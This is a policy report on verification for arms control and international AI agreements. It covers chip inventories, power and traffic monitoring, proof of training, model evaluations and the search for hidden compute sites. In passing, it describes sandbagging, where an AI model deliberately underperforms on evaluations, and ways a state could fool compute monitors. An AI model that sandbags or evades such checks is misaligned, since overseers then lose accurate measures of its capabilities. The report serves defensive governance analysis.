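This case is weaker support for the trade-off than it first appears. By 1972 the United States had given up its biological weapons and saw little military use for them, so it did not press hard for inspection. The trade-off mattered more after the Cold War, when governments tried to add verification to the treaty. American, British and Russian officials began visiting one another's biological sites in the early 1990s, but the visits stopped after disputes about access, especially to Russian military laboratories. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the protocol would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets and still fail to catch cheaters. Daley adds that governments disagreed about export controls, which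 had little to do with what inspectors might see.

### Watching one factory gate

The talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty come closest to a direct test of Coe and Vaynman's theory, because much the same governments first failed to agree and later succeeded. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because the missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover.

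As agreement came closer, American officials found they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American plants, including those working on radar and stealth technology. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

Negotiators addressed the problem by letting inspectors watch a factory without searching it, a method called portal monitoring. The Soviet Union had made the banned SS-20 missile at Votkinsk, where it still made the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from the outside. American inspectors stayed at the factory gate and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold an SS-20. The treaty's x-ray machine could distinguish the missiles by the size of their second stages. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. The arrangement kept much of what happened inside the factories hidden, but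 it did not end suspicion. Soviet officials later complained that the x-ray images showed several centimetres more of each missile than the treaty allowed.

Political leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous. Gorbachev and his advisers decided that their generals were resisting it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the army but would not help the Americans win a war. The trade-off had looked severe in 1983 but looked mild by 1987, partly because of a new device and partly because different people were judging the risk.

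By 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and governments went back to relying on their own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres. American officials said that Russia had first flown the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, they said. Neither test alone would have shown that the missile was illegal. Russia denied the charge and displayed the missile in January 2019, but observers could not determine its range by looking at it.

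The United States left the treaty that August. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the public accusation and withdrawal fit that argument. But the Trump administration also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned, and proof that Russia was complying would not have answered that objection.

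### The buildings next door

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha. The inspectors were right about the declared material but had little means of looking for anything else.

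Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the Security Council ordered it to accept much wider searches. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a government can accept on top of its ordinary inspection agreement. A government that accepts it has to report more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. Most countries have accepted the protocol. But a government planning a secret programme can decline it, and other governments then learn only that it has declined.

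Wider access also meant a greater risk to legitimate secrets, so the protocol allows managed access. A government can protect sensitive things during a visit, provided that the inspectors can still answer the question they came to ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists some of the methods. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and inspectors may have to choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering them all. If one room in 20 contains something illegal and inspectors choose five, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. Over four such visits, the chance rises to 68 per cent if the item stays in the same room.

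Managed access works less well against a government that is hiding something, because a cover can conceal a violation as easily as a trade secret. To prevent this, the convention requires the government to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has covered does not violate the convention. These rules remain untested in the short-notice inspections that any member can demand of another, because no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

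Iraq is also Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence for the trade-off. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes, yet he continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly over his palaces and the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons work, so inspectors needed to question its staff, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons to hide.

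Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq had disarmed and would not have invaded in 2003. This goes further than the evidence. Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, so the Americans had good reason to be suspicious apart from the obstruction. In 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Iraq's disarmament would not be enough to end sanctions, which left Saddam with less to gain from openness. When inspectors returned in late 2002, they entered presidential sites and found no active weapons programme, but the United States still invaded.

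### Counting warheads under covers

New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, so the treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the crew opened its nose but kept the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the crew said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear.

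From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on a more ambitious version of that yes-or-no test, for sealed containers of weapons material. A detector would measure the radiation inside, and a shielded computer would check, for example, whether the container held more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The inspector would see only a green or red light. No treaty has used the system.

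Even a machine that shows only a single light can reveal a lot if inspectors can change the question. An inspector who may ask whether a container holds more than four kilograms, then more than five, will soon know the weight. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possible values, so the two sides must fix the questions in advance. Both must also trust the machine. The inspected side may worry that it secretly records the full measurement, while the inspector may worry that someone has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. Privacy-preserving checks on AI chips face the same problem.

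New START did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, so these remained hidden. Inspections of what it did cover worked for nine years. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after the invasion. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, and it expired in February 2026.

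Russia had accepted these inspections for years, and they had not become more revealing in 2022, but Russia's relationship with the United States had changed. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more broadly that governments must be willing to strike a deal before it makes sense to ask how they could enforce one.

### How much the trade-off explains

The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied are important cases, accounting for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that share does not show how many agreements failed because of the trade-off, since several of these rivalries had other causes that would have made agreement difficult anyway.

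The theory is also hard to test from outside government, because someone can always say that the trade-off must have been mild if governments sign a treaty with inspections and severe if they refuse. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using internal documents that show what officials feared at the time. The British papers on empty stocks and the Iraqi recordings are strong evidence because the officials had no reason to invent a fear of inspection when communicating with one another.

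The history better supports a more modest claim, that showing inspectors less can make an agreement possible for governments that already want one. The INF Treaty and New START would have been much harder to conclude without instruments and procedures that limited what inspectors saw, and these worked even though the governments remained deeply suspicious of each other. Vaynman's later work traces the wish for an agreement to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control.

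### Which nuclear tools suit AI

The IAEA has spent decades checking a technology with both civilian and military uses, so people often propose it as a model for AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes, leaving aside whether the world needs a similar agency for AI. Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and these are the hardest to transfer because a chip gives off nothing comparable to radiation that would show how it has been used. Krawec discusses three tools that do have counterparts in AI.

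A database of public information is the easiest measure to copy for AI. Twice a day, the IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some governments tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore. AI companies already publish documents describing their models' capabilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or the results of safety tests. But companies are less likely to volunteer information when they have something to hide.

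A cap on computing would depend most on an itemised inventory, a tool to which Krawec gives a low rating. Nuclear plants must list all their material, and the IAEA compares the lists with deliveries, removals and what inspectors find. The same method would work for chips. If a data centre began the year with 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors count 112,000, someone has to explain what happened to the other 3,000. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in the pipes of a processing plant, though counting them would not show what they had computed. The obstacle is political, since no international body has the power to demand such lists.

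The ratings therefore measure how soon a tool could be introduced, and the tools that could be introduced soonest would do the least to catch a cheater. Krawec's more useful lesson may be that the IAEA relies on several tools together. It compares what governments report with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal, so a false declaration has to match both the inspectors' findings and the other sources. The agency missed Iraq's undeclared buildings when it concentrated on checking declarations.

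Krawec proposes that chip inventories should go confidentially to the central body, as nuclear declarations do. Coe and Vaynman also think a trusted third party might resolve the trade-off, because it could report whether a government was complying and reveal nothing else. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the CIA still infiltrated their teams. A government would therefore want to know who else might read the list of data centres it handed over.

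## Can declared AI computing be checked without exposing secrets?

A list of data centres is sensitive, but a record of what their chips have computed is far more so. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, as Mauricio Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A full record of AI computing would contain model weights, training data and code that a rival would want to steal. Inspectors therefore need ways to check the record without reading it.

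Suppose a government declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and says that last month they were used only to train one permitted model and answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them. They would also have to confirm that the declared work took place, that it accounts for everything the chips did, and that the new model meets any safety rules in the agreement. A government that wanted to cheat would target the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by its weakest part. Undeclared sites require other methods.

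### Counting and guarding the chips

Counting chips is the easiest check. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, so inspectors can pick numbers at random from the declared inventory and ask to see those chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that a government unwilling to admit foreign inspectors could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. A count proves only how much computing capacity a site has. It also exposes the site's location and size, and anything inspectors see on the way in that managed access fails to cover.

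In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated that governments could set up a registry and physical counts within a year, because these need no new technology. Jointly watched exits, like the factory gate at Votkinsk, might take up to two years. In 2026, the authority to do either is still missing.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location without visiting the country. Several servers around the world would send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. An operator could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. The check would reveal only a rough location. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret number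 called a private key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is two to four years away, mainly because they doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a state.

The same doubt applies to any equipment that a government keeps in its own building. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, but most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector could see the damage later. Seals and cameras therefore only have to reveal tampering, not prevent it, and inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. These measures expose very little, since a camera pointed at a server doesn't show the data inside. Scher and Thiergart expected tamper-evident packaging for chips to take one to five years.

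A stronger version would put servers in boxes that disable the chips if anyone opens them, or that block forbidden work. These boxes would enforce the agreement as well as verify it, so they would carry the same risk of a hostile shutdown as giving each signatory a key to the others' AI infrastructure. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk. The shared keys have no prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and their designers would still have to decide what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

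### Measuring power and network traffic

Once inspectors know which chips are present, they can try to learn what the chips are doing without having access to them. A meter on the power supply shows how hard a chip is working, and different kinds of work draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that software using these patterns distinguished between training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families that were new to it.

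That figure is less reassuring when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors take 10,000 readings, 100 of them from hidden training, and the software misclassifies 3 per cent of each kind. It catches 97 of the 100 but also raises 297 false alarms, so about three in four alarms are false. A government can also disguise training as inference. Scher and Thiergart think many methods of this kind would be easy to fool this way if a state accepted, say, 20 per cent slower training.

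They suggest a more reliable method, in which inspectors briefly see the code of each permitted job and record its power pattern. After that, the inspectors only need to check that the pattern stays the same. Nobody yet knows how stable these patterns are over time or how often inspectors should follow up an alarm. Earlier studies identified supercomputer jobs by their power use, but the operators were not trying to hide anything. The method also briefly exposes AI code, which a government in a tense rivalry might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

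In Baker and colleagues' method, inspectors use power readings to estimate the total computing the chips did, then subtract the declared work. In the example, if the estimate is accurate to within 3 per cent, the operator could hide the work of 3,000 chips running all month. Twenty data centres of the same size could together hide the work of 60,000. Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That share becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

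Network traffic gives more detail. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, and a network tap can copy a sample of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. But the copies would contain the developer's most valuable secrets, and they would be useless if the traffic was encrypted and inspectors had no key. The best taps would also have to sit inside connections that manufacturers build into the same package as the chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that the hardware around the chips would need redesigning.

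*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the edge of the data centre instead. Inspectors would keep a timestamped hash of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from it or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for all the recorded traffic. This exposes almost nothing and is meant to reveal undeclared work, but it doesn't show whether the declared work was allowed.

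Inspectors could also limit traffic between groups of chips instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. Text answers to customers would fit through the slow connection, but the corrections exchanged in a large training run would not. If a model needed 100,000 training steps, each group had to send out 500 gigabytes of corrections per step, and the limit were 100 megabytes a second, communication alone would take almost 16 years. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

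Limiting communication becomes less effective as researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. If a new method cut the traffic by 99%, the 16 years would shrink to about two months. A limit strict enough to guard against such methods might also block permitted services that produce images or video, which use far more data than text.

### Security features on the chip

AI chips could use two existing features to report their own work more precisely than any meter. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Confidential computing lets two parties feed secret data into a program that both have approved. The chip runs the program and signs the result without showing either party the other's data. With both features, a chip could certify that a model came from particular code and data, and inspectors would see only the certificate. Nvidia, Google, Huawei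 and Graphcore have built versions of confidential computing or announced plans for them.

In principle, this approach proves the most and exposes the least, but it relies on security that may not withstand an attack by a state. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Chip makers also have commercial reasons to put speed first, and they usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made. According to the 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, current protections were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's key.

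One option is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so replacing everything sold since would cost much more. A cheaper option is to keep the existing chips under cameras and seals, which would make attacks requiring physical access visible but would not help against attacks made through software.

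Another option is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof box, to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. The processor would not have to be fast, so engineers could keep its design simple and test it thoroughly. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the device would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips. They estimated that building equally secure features into the AI chips themselves would take three to five years.

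### Proof of training

Even a perfect meter shows only that a chip was used for training. Inspectors need to check the developer's account of the training to find out what was trained. Shavit described a way to do this in 2023, now generally called proof of training.

It relies on the fact that how a developer trains a model almost entirely determines the model's weights. At random moments, built-in software on each chip would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory and record a hash of them. The developer would keep a transcript of the whole run, including the settings, the training data in order, and regular copies of all the weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors would at first receive only hashes of the transcript. These would commit the developer to one version of it, because any later change would produce different hashes.

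Inspectors would then examine randomly chosen chips and collect the saved hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript of training that leads to the hashed weights. The records themselves would go into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured and cut off from the outside world. The cluster would check that the records match the hashes, choose segments at random, and repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next. A segment passes if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. The cluster could also check that the run stayed under a cap or used no forbidden data. Inspectors would learn only whether the run passed.

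Shavit adapted this from proof of learning, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues that lets developers prove they own a model. A thief who wants to claim someone else's model does not know how the owner trained it and would not spend more on a forgery than on training a model from scratch. Verifying a treaty is harder because a government hiding a violation has the true records and might willingly spend twice that amount.

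### How far sixty checks go

Suppose 5 per cent of the segments in a transcript are false. One random check then has a 95 per cent chance of landing on an honest segment. Sixty checks all land on honest segments with probability 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent, so they find at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.95^60, about 95 per cent. The length of the run hardly matters. Sixty checks work as well on a million segments as on ten thousand, but the share of false segments matters a great deal:

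| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

How much of a training run a cheater would have to misreport depends on the rule. A developer hiding a run twice as large as a cap allows would have to falsify or leave out much of it. But a short period of training on forbidden data might take up less than 1 per cent of the run, and sixty checks would probably miss it.

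The calculation assumes that the developer committed to the records before anyone chose the segments and could not predict the choice. It also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If a false segment passed half the time, sixty checks would detect one only 78 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need 119 checks to get back to 95 per cent. The checks cover only the work in the transcript. Inspectors would have to find any work the developer left out from the hashes saved on the chips or from the measurements of power and traffic.

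Finally, the calculation assumes that honest segments always pass, which is hard to guarantee. The same training steps give slightly different results on different equipment, and these differences grow as training goes on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a repeated run whose hash differs from the original "proves nothing". Inspectors therefore have to accept results within a certain distance of the original. Too wide a margin lets forgeries pass, but if the margin is so narrow that one honest segment in 400 fails, sixty checks will wrongly flag an honest developer 14 per cent of the time. In the invented treaty, a committed government left when it put the chance of a false accusation above about 13 per cent. A failed segment should therefore lead to more checks and questions before anyone makes an accusation.

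The checks need much less computing than the original training, but not a trivial amount. Suppose the run used all 100,000 chips for 100 days and the developer divided it into 10,000 segments. Checking sixty segments, or 0.6 per cent of the run, would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips 60 days. With ten times as many segments, checking sixty would take six days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

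Shavit used similar arithmetic to estimate how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses some of them for a month-long training run of about 10^25 calculations. If each chip saves a copy of its weights every ten days on average, inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run by examining 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month. To cover 10 million somewhat faster chips worldwide, they would need to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion to the world's stock of chips, but fall if the agreement covered only larger runs.

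These figures also depend on chips having the necessary software, which many older chips could not run securely. The software also could not easily distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first and press owners to include more over time.

### What researchers have built since 2023

Researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof of learning. Shavit suggested several defences against forged transcripts but left a provably secure method to later work. Developers could start every run from random weights produced by an agreed method, so that they could not present the continuation of an old run as a new one. They could also commit to their settings and data before training began, when they could not yet know which weights the chips would save. That is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which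 a model learns from its own attempts and so produces part of its training data during the run. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would never know all the tests a transcript had to pass.

Several systems from 2026 put parts of the idea into practice for other purposes. *SciCheck* (2026) lets scientists check one another's training runs. The scientist publishes a hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier then picks segments using a number that did not exist when the hash was published, such as one from the next entry in a public ledger. The scientist keeps only the chosen segments, which solves much of the storage problem. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets customers who pay a company to fine-tune or run a model check the work by recomputing blocks of it in a protected part of a processor, allowing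 for small numerical differences. Each block can be checked separately, so adding processors speeds up the process.

*AIBoMGen* (2026), a working demonstration, takes a simpler approach. The developer hands its model and data to a platform, which runs the training and signs the records so that anyone can later detect changes to those records. That suits a company dealing with a regulator it trusts, but two rival governments would first have to agree on who runs the platform.

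These projects show that committing to records and recomputing parts of them is practical when the main worry is a dishonest scientist or supplier. They are much weaker evidence that this would work against a state that controls the building, the staff and possibly the chip factory, and that can spend more on a forgery than on the training.

### Testing the finished model

An agreement might allow large training runs but require tests before a company releases the model, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the testers want to keep their questions secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare the model to pass.

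Confidential computing is designed for this situation, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the tests in a trusted cluster in case the security of the first chips fails. To check that a government hasn't submitted a weaker model for testing, inspectors can compare the hash of the tested weights with the hashes of the weights in training and in use. If the model changes after the test, its hash will change too.

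A test with a single pass-or-fail answer reveals very little. A million such answers would fit into 125 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model may take up a terabyte, 8 million times as much. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because a better training method might fit on a page. The two sides would therefore still have to agree in advance on what inspectors could ask, as they would for inspections of sealed warhead containers.

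The tests themselves are the weaker part. MIRI's *Summary* concludes that in 2026 the abilities of AI systems are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. A model that shows a dangerous skill in a test gives good evidence that it has the skill, but a model that doesn't may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. A model may also perform below its real ability, a problem known as sandbagging that Harack and colleagues list as still open. If that happened, secure equipment would accurately report a misleading score.

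MIRI replies that evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress. That is plausible, but it doesn't help governments that want reliable tests before they sign. They could begin with rules about quantities that are easier to measure, such as training compute. Test results could then prompt closer inspection, but a low score alone would not clear a model.

### Equipment the other side built

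These methods raise the same mutual suspicion as the warhead detectors, and also the fear that a device installed in a data centre could sabotage it. Advanced chips are especially hard to trust, since Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to check a chip's whole structure after manufacture without destroying it.

They recommend avoiding advanced chips wherever possible. A meter or a network device can use older technology, which the two governments could manufacture together or test more easily. Each government could also take apart a random sample of the devices. Sampling gives less protection here than with training records, because a cheater needs many false segments to hide a large run, while a spy might need only one altered device. The inspected country should therefore also keep the devices off the internet and control everything that leaves them, so that an altered device can't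 send out what it records.

The trusted cluster is harder because it needs AI chips to repeat AI training. If it uses the same kind of chips as the developer, inspectors may worry that the chips have hidden functions. The developer could convert its code to run on chips that the inspectors supply, but the results would differ more from the originals, and inspectors would have to accept larger differences. Inspectors could also simulate the developer's chips on equipment they trust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this would be about 10,000 times slower, so a segment that originally took an hour would take more than a year. Simulation could settle a dispute about a tiny piece of work but could not replace routine checks.

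Harack and colleagues propose that the governments build and guard a neutral data centre together. Data would enter encrypted, and neither side could read it. The centre would be an obvious target for spies, and their report lists securing it against everyone among the main research tasks.

### When the checks could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They think some devices outside the chip might take only several months to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor beside each chip would take two or three years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about such equipment because precise monitoring could require one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them, and several of the methods for interpreting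 the data do not exist yet.

The reports' timelines differ partly because they cover different things. A simple device that hashes network traffic could be ready long before a complete system that a rival has tried and failed to break. But the reports do disagree about the security features in existing chips. Harack and colleagues think these features could soon be used for an important share of AI computing, while Baker and colleagues think that neither the current generation of chips nor the next is likely to be secure enough. The record of past failures supports Baker and colleagues, at least for an agreement in which one undetected violation could be decisive.

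The reports agree less independently than it seems, because some share authors. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's report and Harack's, and Scher co-wrote Harack's as well as his own. The reports' time estimates also count only from when someone funds the work. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for the leading design for secure devices beside the chip, and announcements of another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for such hardware more broadly. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location checks on chips were at least two years away. In 2026, MIRI's *Summary* still described the necessary protection against tampering as something to be developed.

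Until the equipment is ready, inspectors would have to rely more on people. Baker and colleagues describe six verification layers, three of which are technical: security features on the chip, network taps, and sensors combined with repeated training. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think any one of the six could in principle verify compliance on its own, though they are unsure how reliable the human ones would be. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend mainly on staff, but they note that governments could organise interviews and whistleblower programmes comparatively quickly. Falsifying the records of a large training run would probably take many people; OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. This protection against cheating will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

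## Can hidden AI computing and research be found?

Inspectors could check every declared data centre and still miss a violation, because a government that meant to cheat would do so at an undeclared site, as Iraq did with its nuclear weapons programme before 1991. A clean inspection report would therefore be weak evidence of compliance with an AI agreement unless inspectors had a good chance of finding hidden computing capacity.

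### How far a clean report should raise confidence

In the invented treaty, government A had to be 60 per cent confident that B was committed before it would sign without inspection or a concession. Suppose A starts out 50 per cent confident, and the two governments first try a one-year freeze during which inspectors report no violations.

If 100 governments were in B's position, with 50 committed and 50 cheating, all 50 committed governments would get a clean report. If inspectors find half of all violations, 25 cheaters also get a clean report, so 50 of the 75 clean reports belong to committed governments. A's confidence that B is committed should then rise to 67 per cent, and A can sign. If inspectors find only one violation in five, 40 cheaters get a clean report. A's confidence then rises to only 56 per cent (50 out of 90), and A still refuses.

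These figures assume that inspectors never falsely accuse a committed government, that A knows how many violations they miss, and that every uncommitted government cheats during the trial. But an uncommitted government might comply for a year to win the larger treaty. If half of them did so, inspectors who found half of all violations would raise A's confidence to only 57 per cent. A would also struggle to estimate how many violations the inspectors miss, because there is no record of sites that nobody finds.

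Repeating the inspection helps only if each inspection has a new chance of finding a violation. If inspectors have an independent one-in-five chance each year, a second clean report raises A's confidence to 61 per cent, and a fifth clean report raises it to 75 per cent. But inspectors may find one violation in five because only one hidden site in five is a kind they can detect. They would then miss the other four every year, and A's confidence should stay at 56 per cent however many clean reports it receives.

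Better checks at declared sites add little if cheaters avoid those sites. Suppose 90 per cent of violations happen at hidden sites, and inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 10 per cent at hidden ones. Overall, they catch 18.5 per cent. Catching every violation at declared sites would raise the total to 19 per cent, while catching half of those at hidden sites would raise it to 54.5 per cent.

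### Three ways to lose control of chips

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide the control of AI chips into three problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals by the problem each addresses and found that the proposals focused mostly on monitored chips. Six proposals include satellite searches for hidden sites and five include protections for whistleblowers, but two have no measure for finding hidden capacity.

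Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as a violation comes to require fewer chips, the search for hidden capacity fails first, because smaller sites are harder to find. Monitoring still works, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Tracking new chips also still works, because only a few companies can make them.

Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It also assumes that each country carries out its own controls properly, and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's controls. Chip tracking may therefore be less secure between rivals than the comparison suggests, since a government that planned to cheat could falsify its records.

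### How small a site satellites can recognise

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a site of this size may cover only 2,000 square metres but needs cooling normally found on much larger buildings. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and one a hundredth of that size has no distinctive outward feature.

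The threshold of 10 megawatts rests on one test of image-recognition software, which identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country. If software scanned 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

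The size that matters depends on what an agreement bans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, which is less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. Their draft sets deadlines for bringing existing chips under monitoring, starting with the largest sites:

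| Size of site, in H100s | Time needed to reach the banned level | Can satellites recognise it? | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes, unless well hidden | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually, unless hidden | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Seldom | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

For sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, each deadline is about how long the site would need to break the cap. Smaller sites are harder to find, but they take longer to break the cap, so searchers have more time. The extra time helps only if searchers can find the sites by some means other than satellites.

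Better algorithms steadily reduce this advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would then need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. In roughly two years, it would shrink from a site that analysts can usually recognise in satellite images to one they would probably miss.

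A government that deliberately hid a site would have an even better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out. They consider this range very uncertain because little public research has examined what a determined state could conceal.

### Following the chips from the factory

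Sales records can show that chips exist even when no satellite can find them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had identified the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but had traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would also be a rough upper limit on the number of chips at the largest hidden site.

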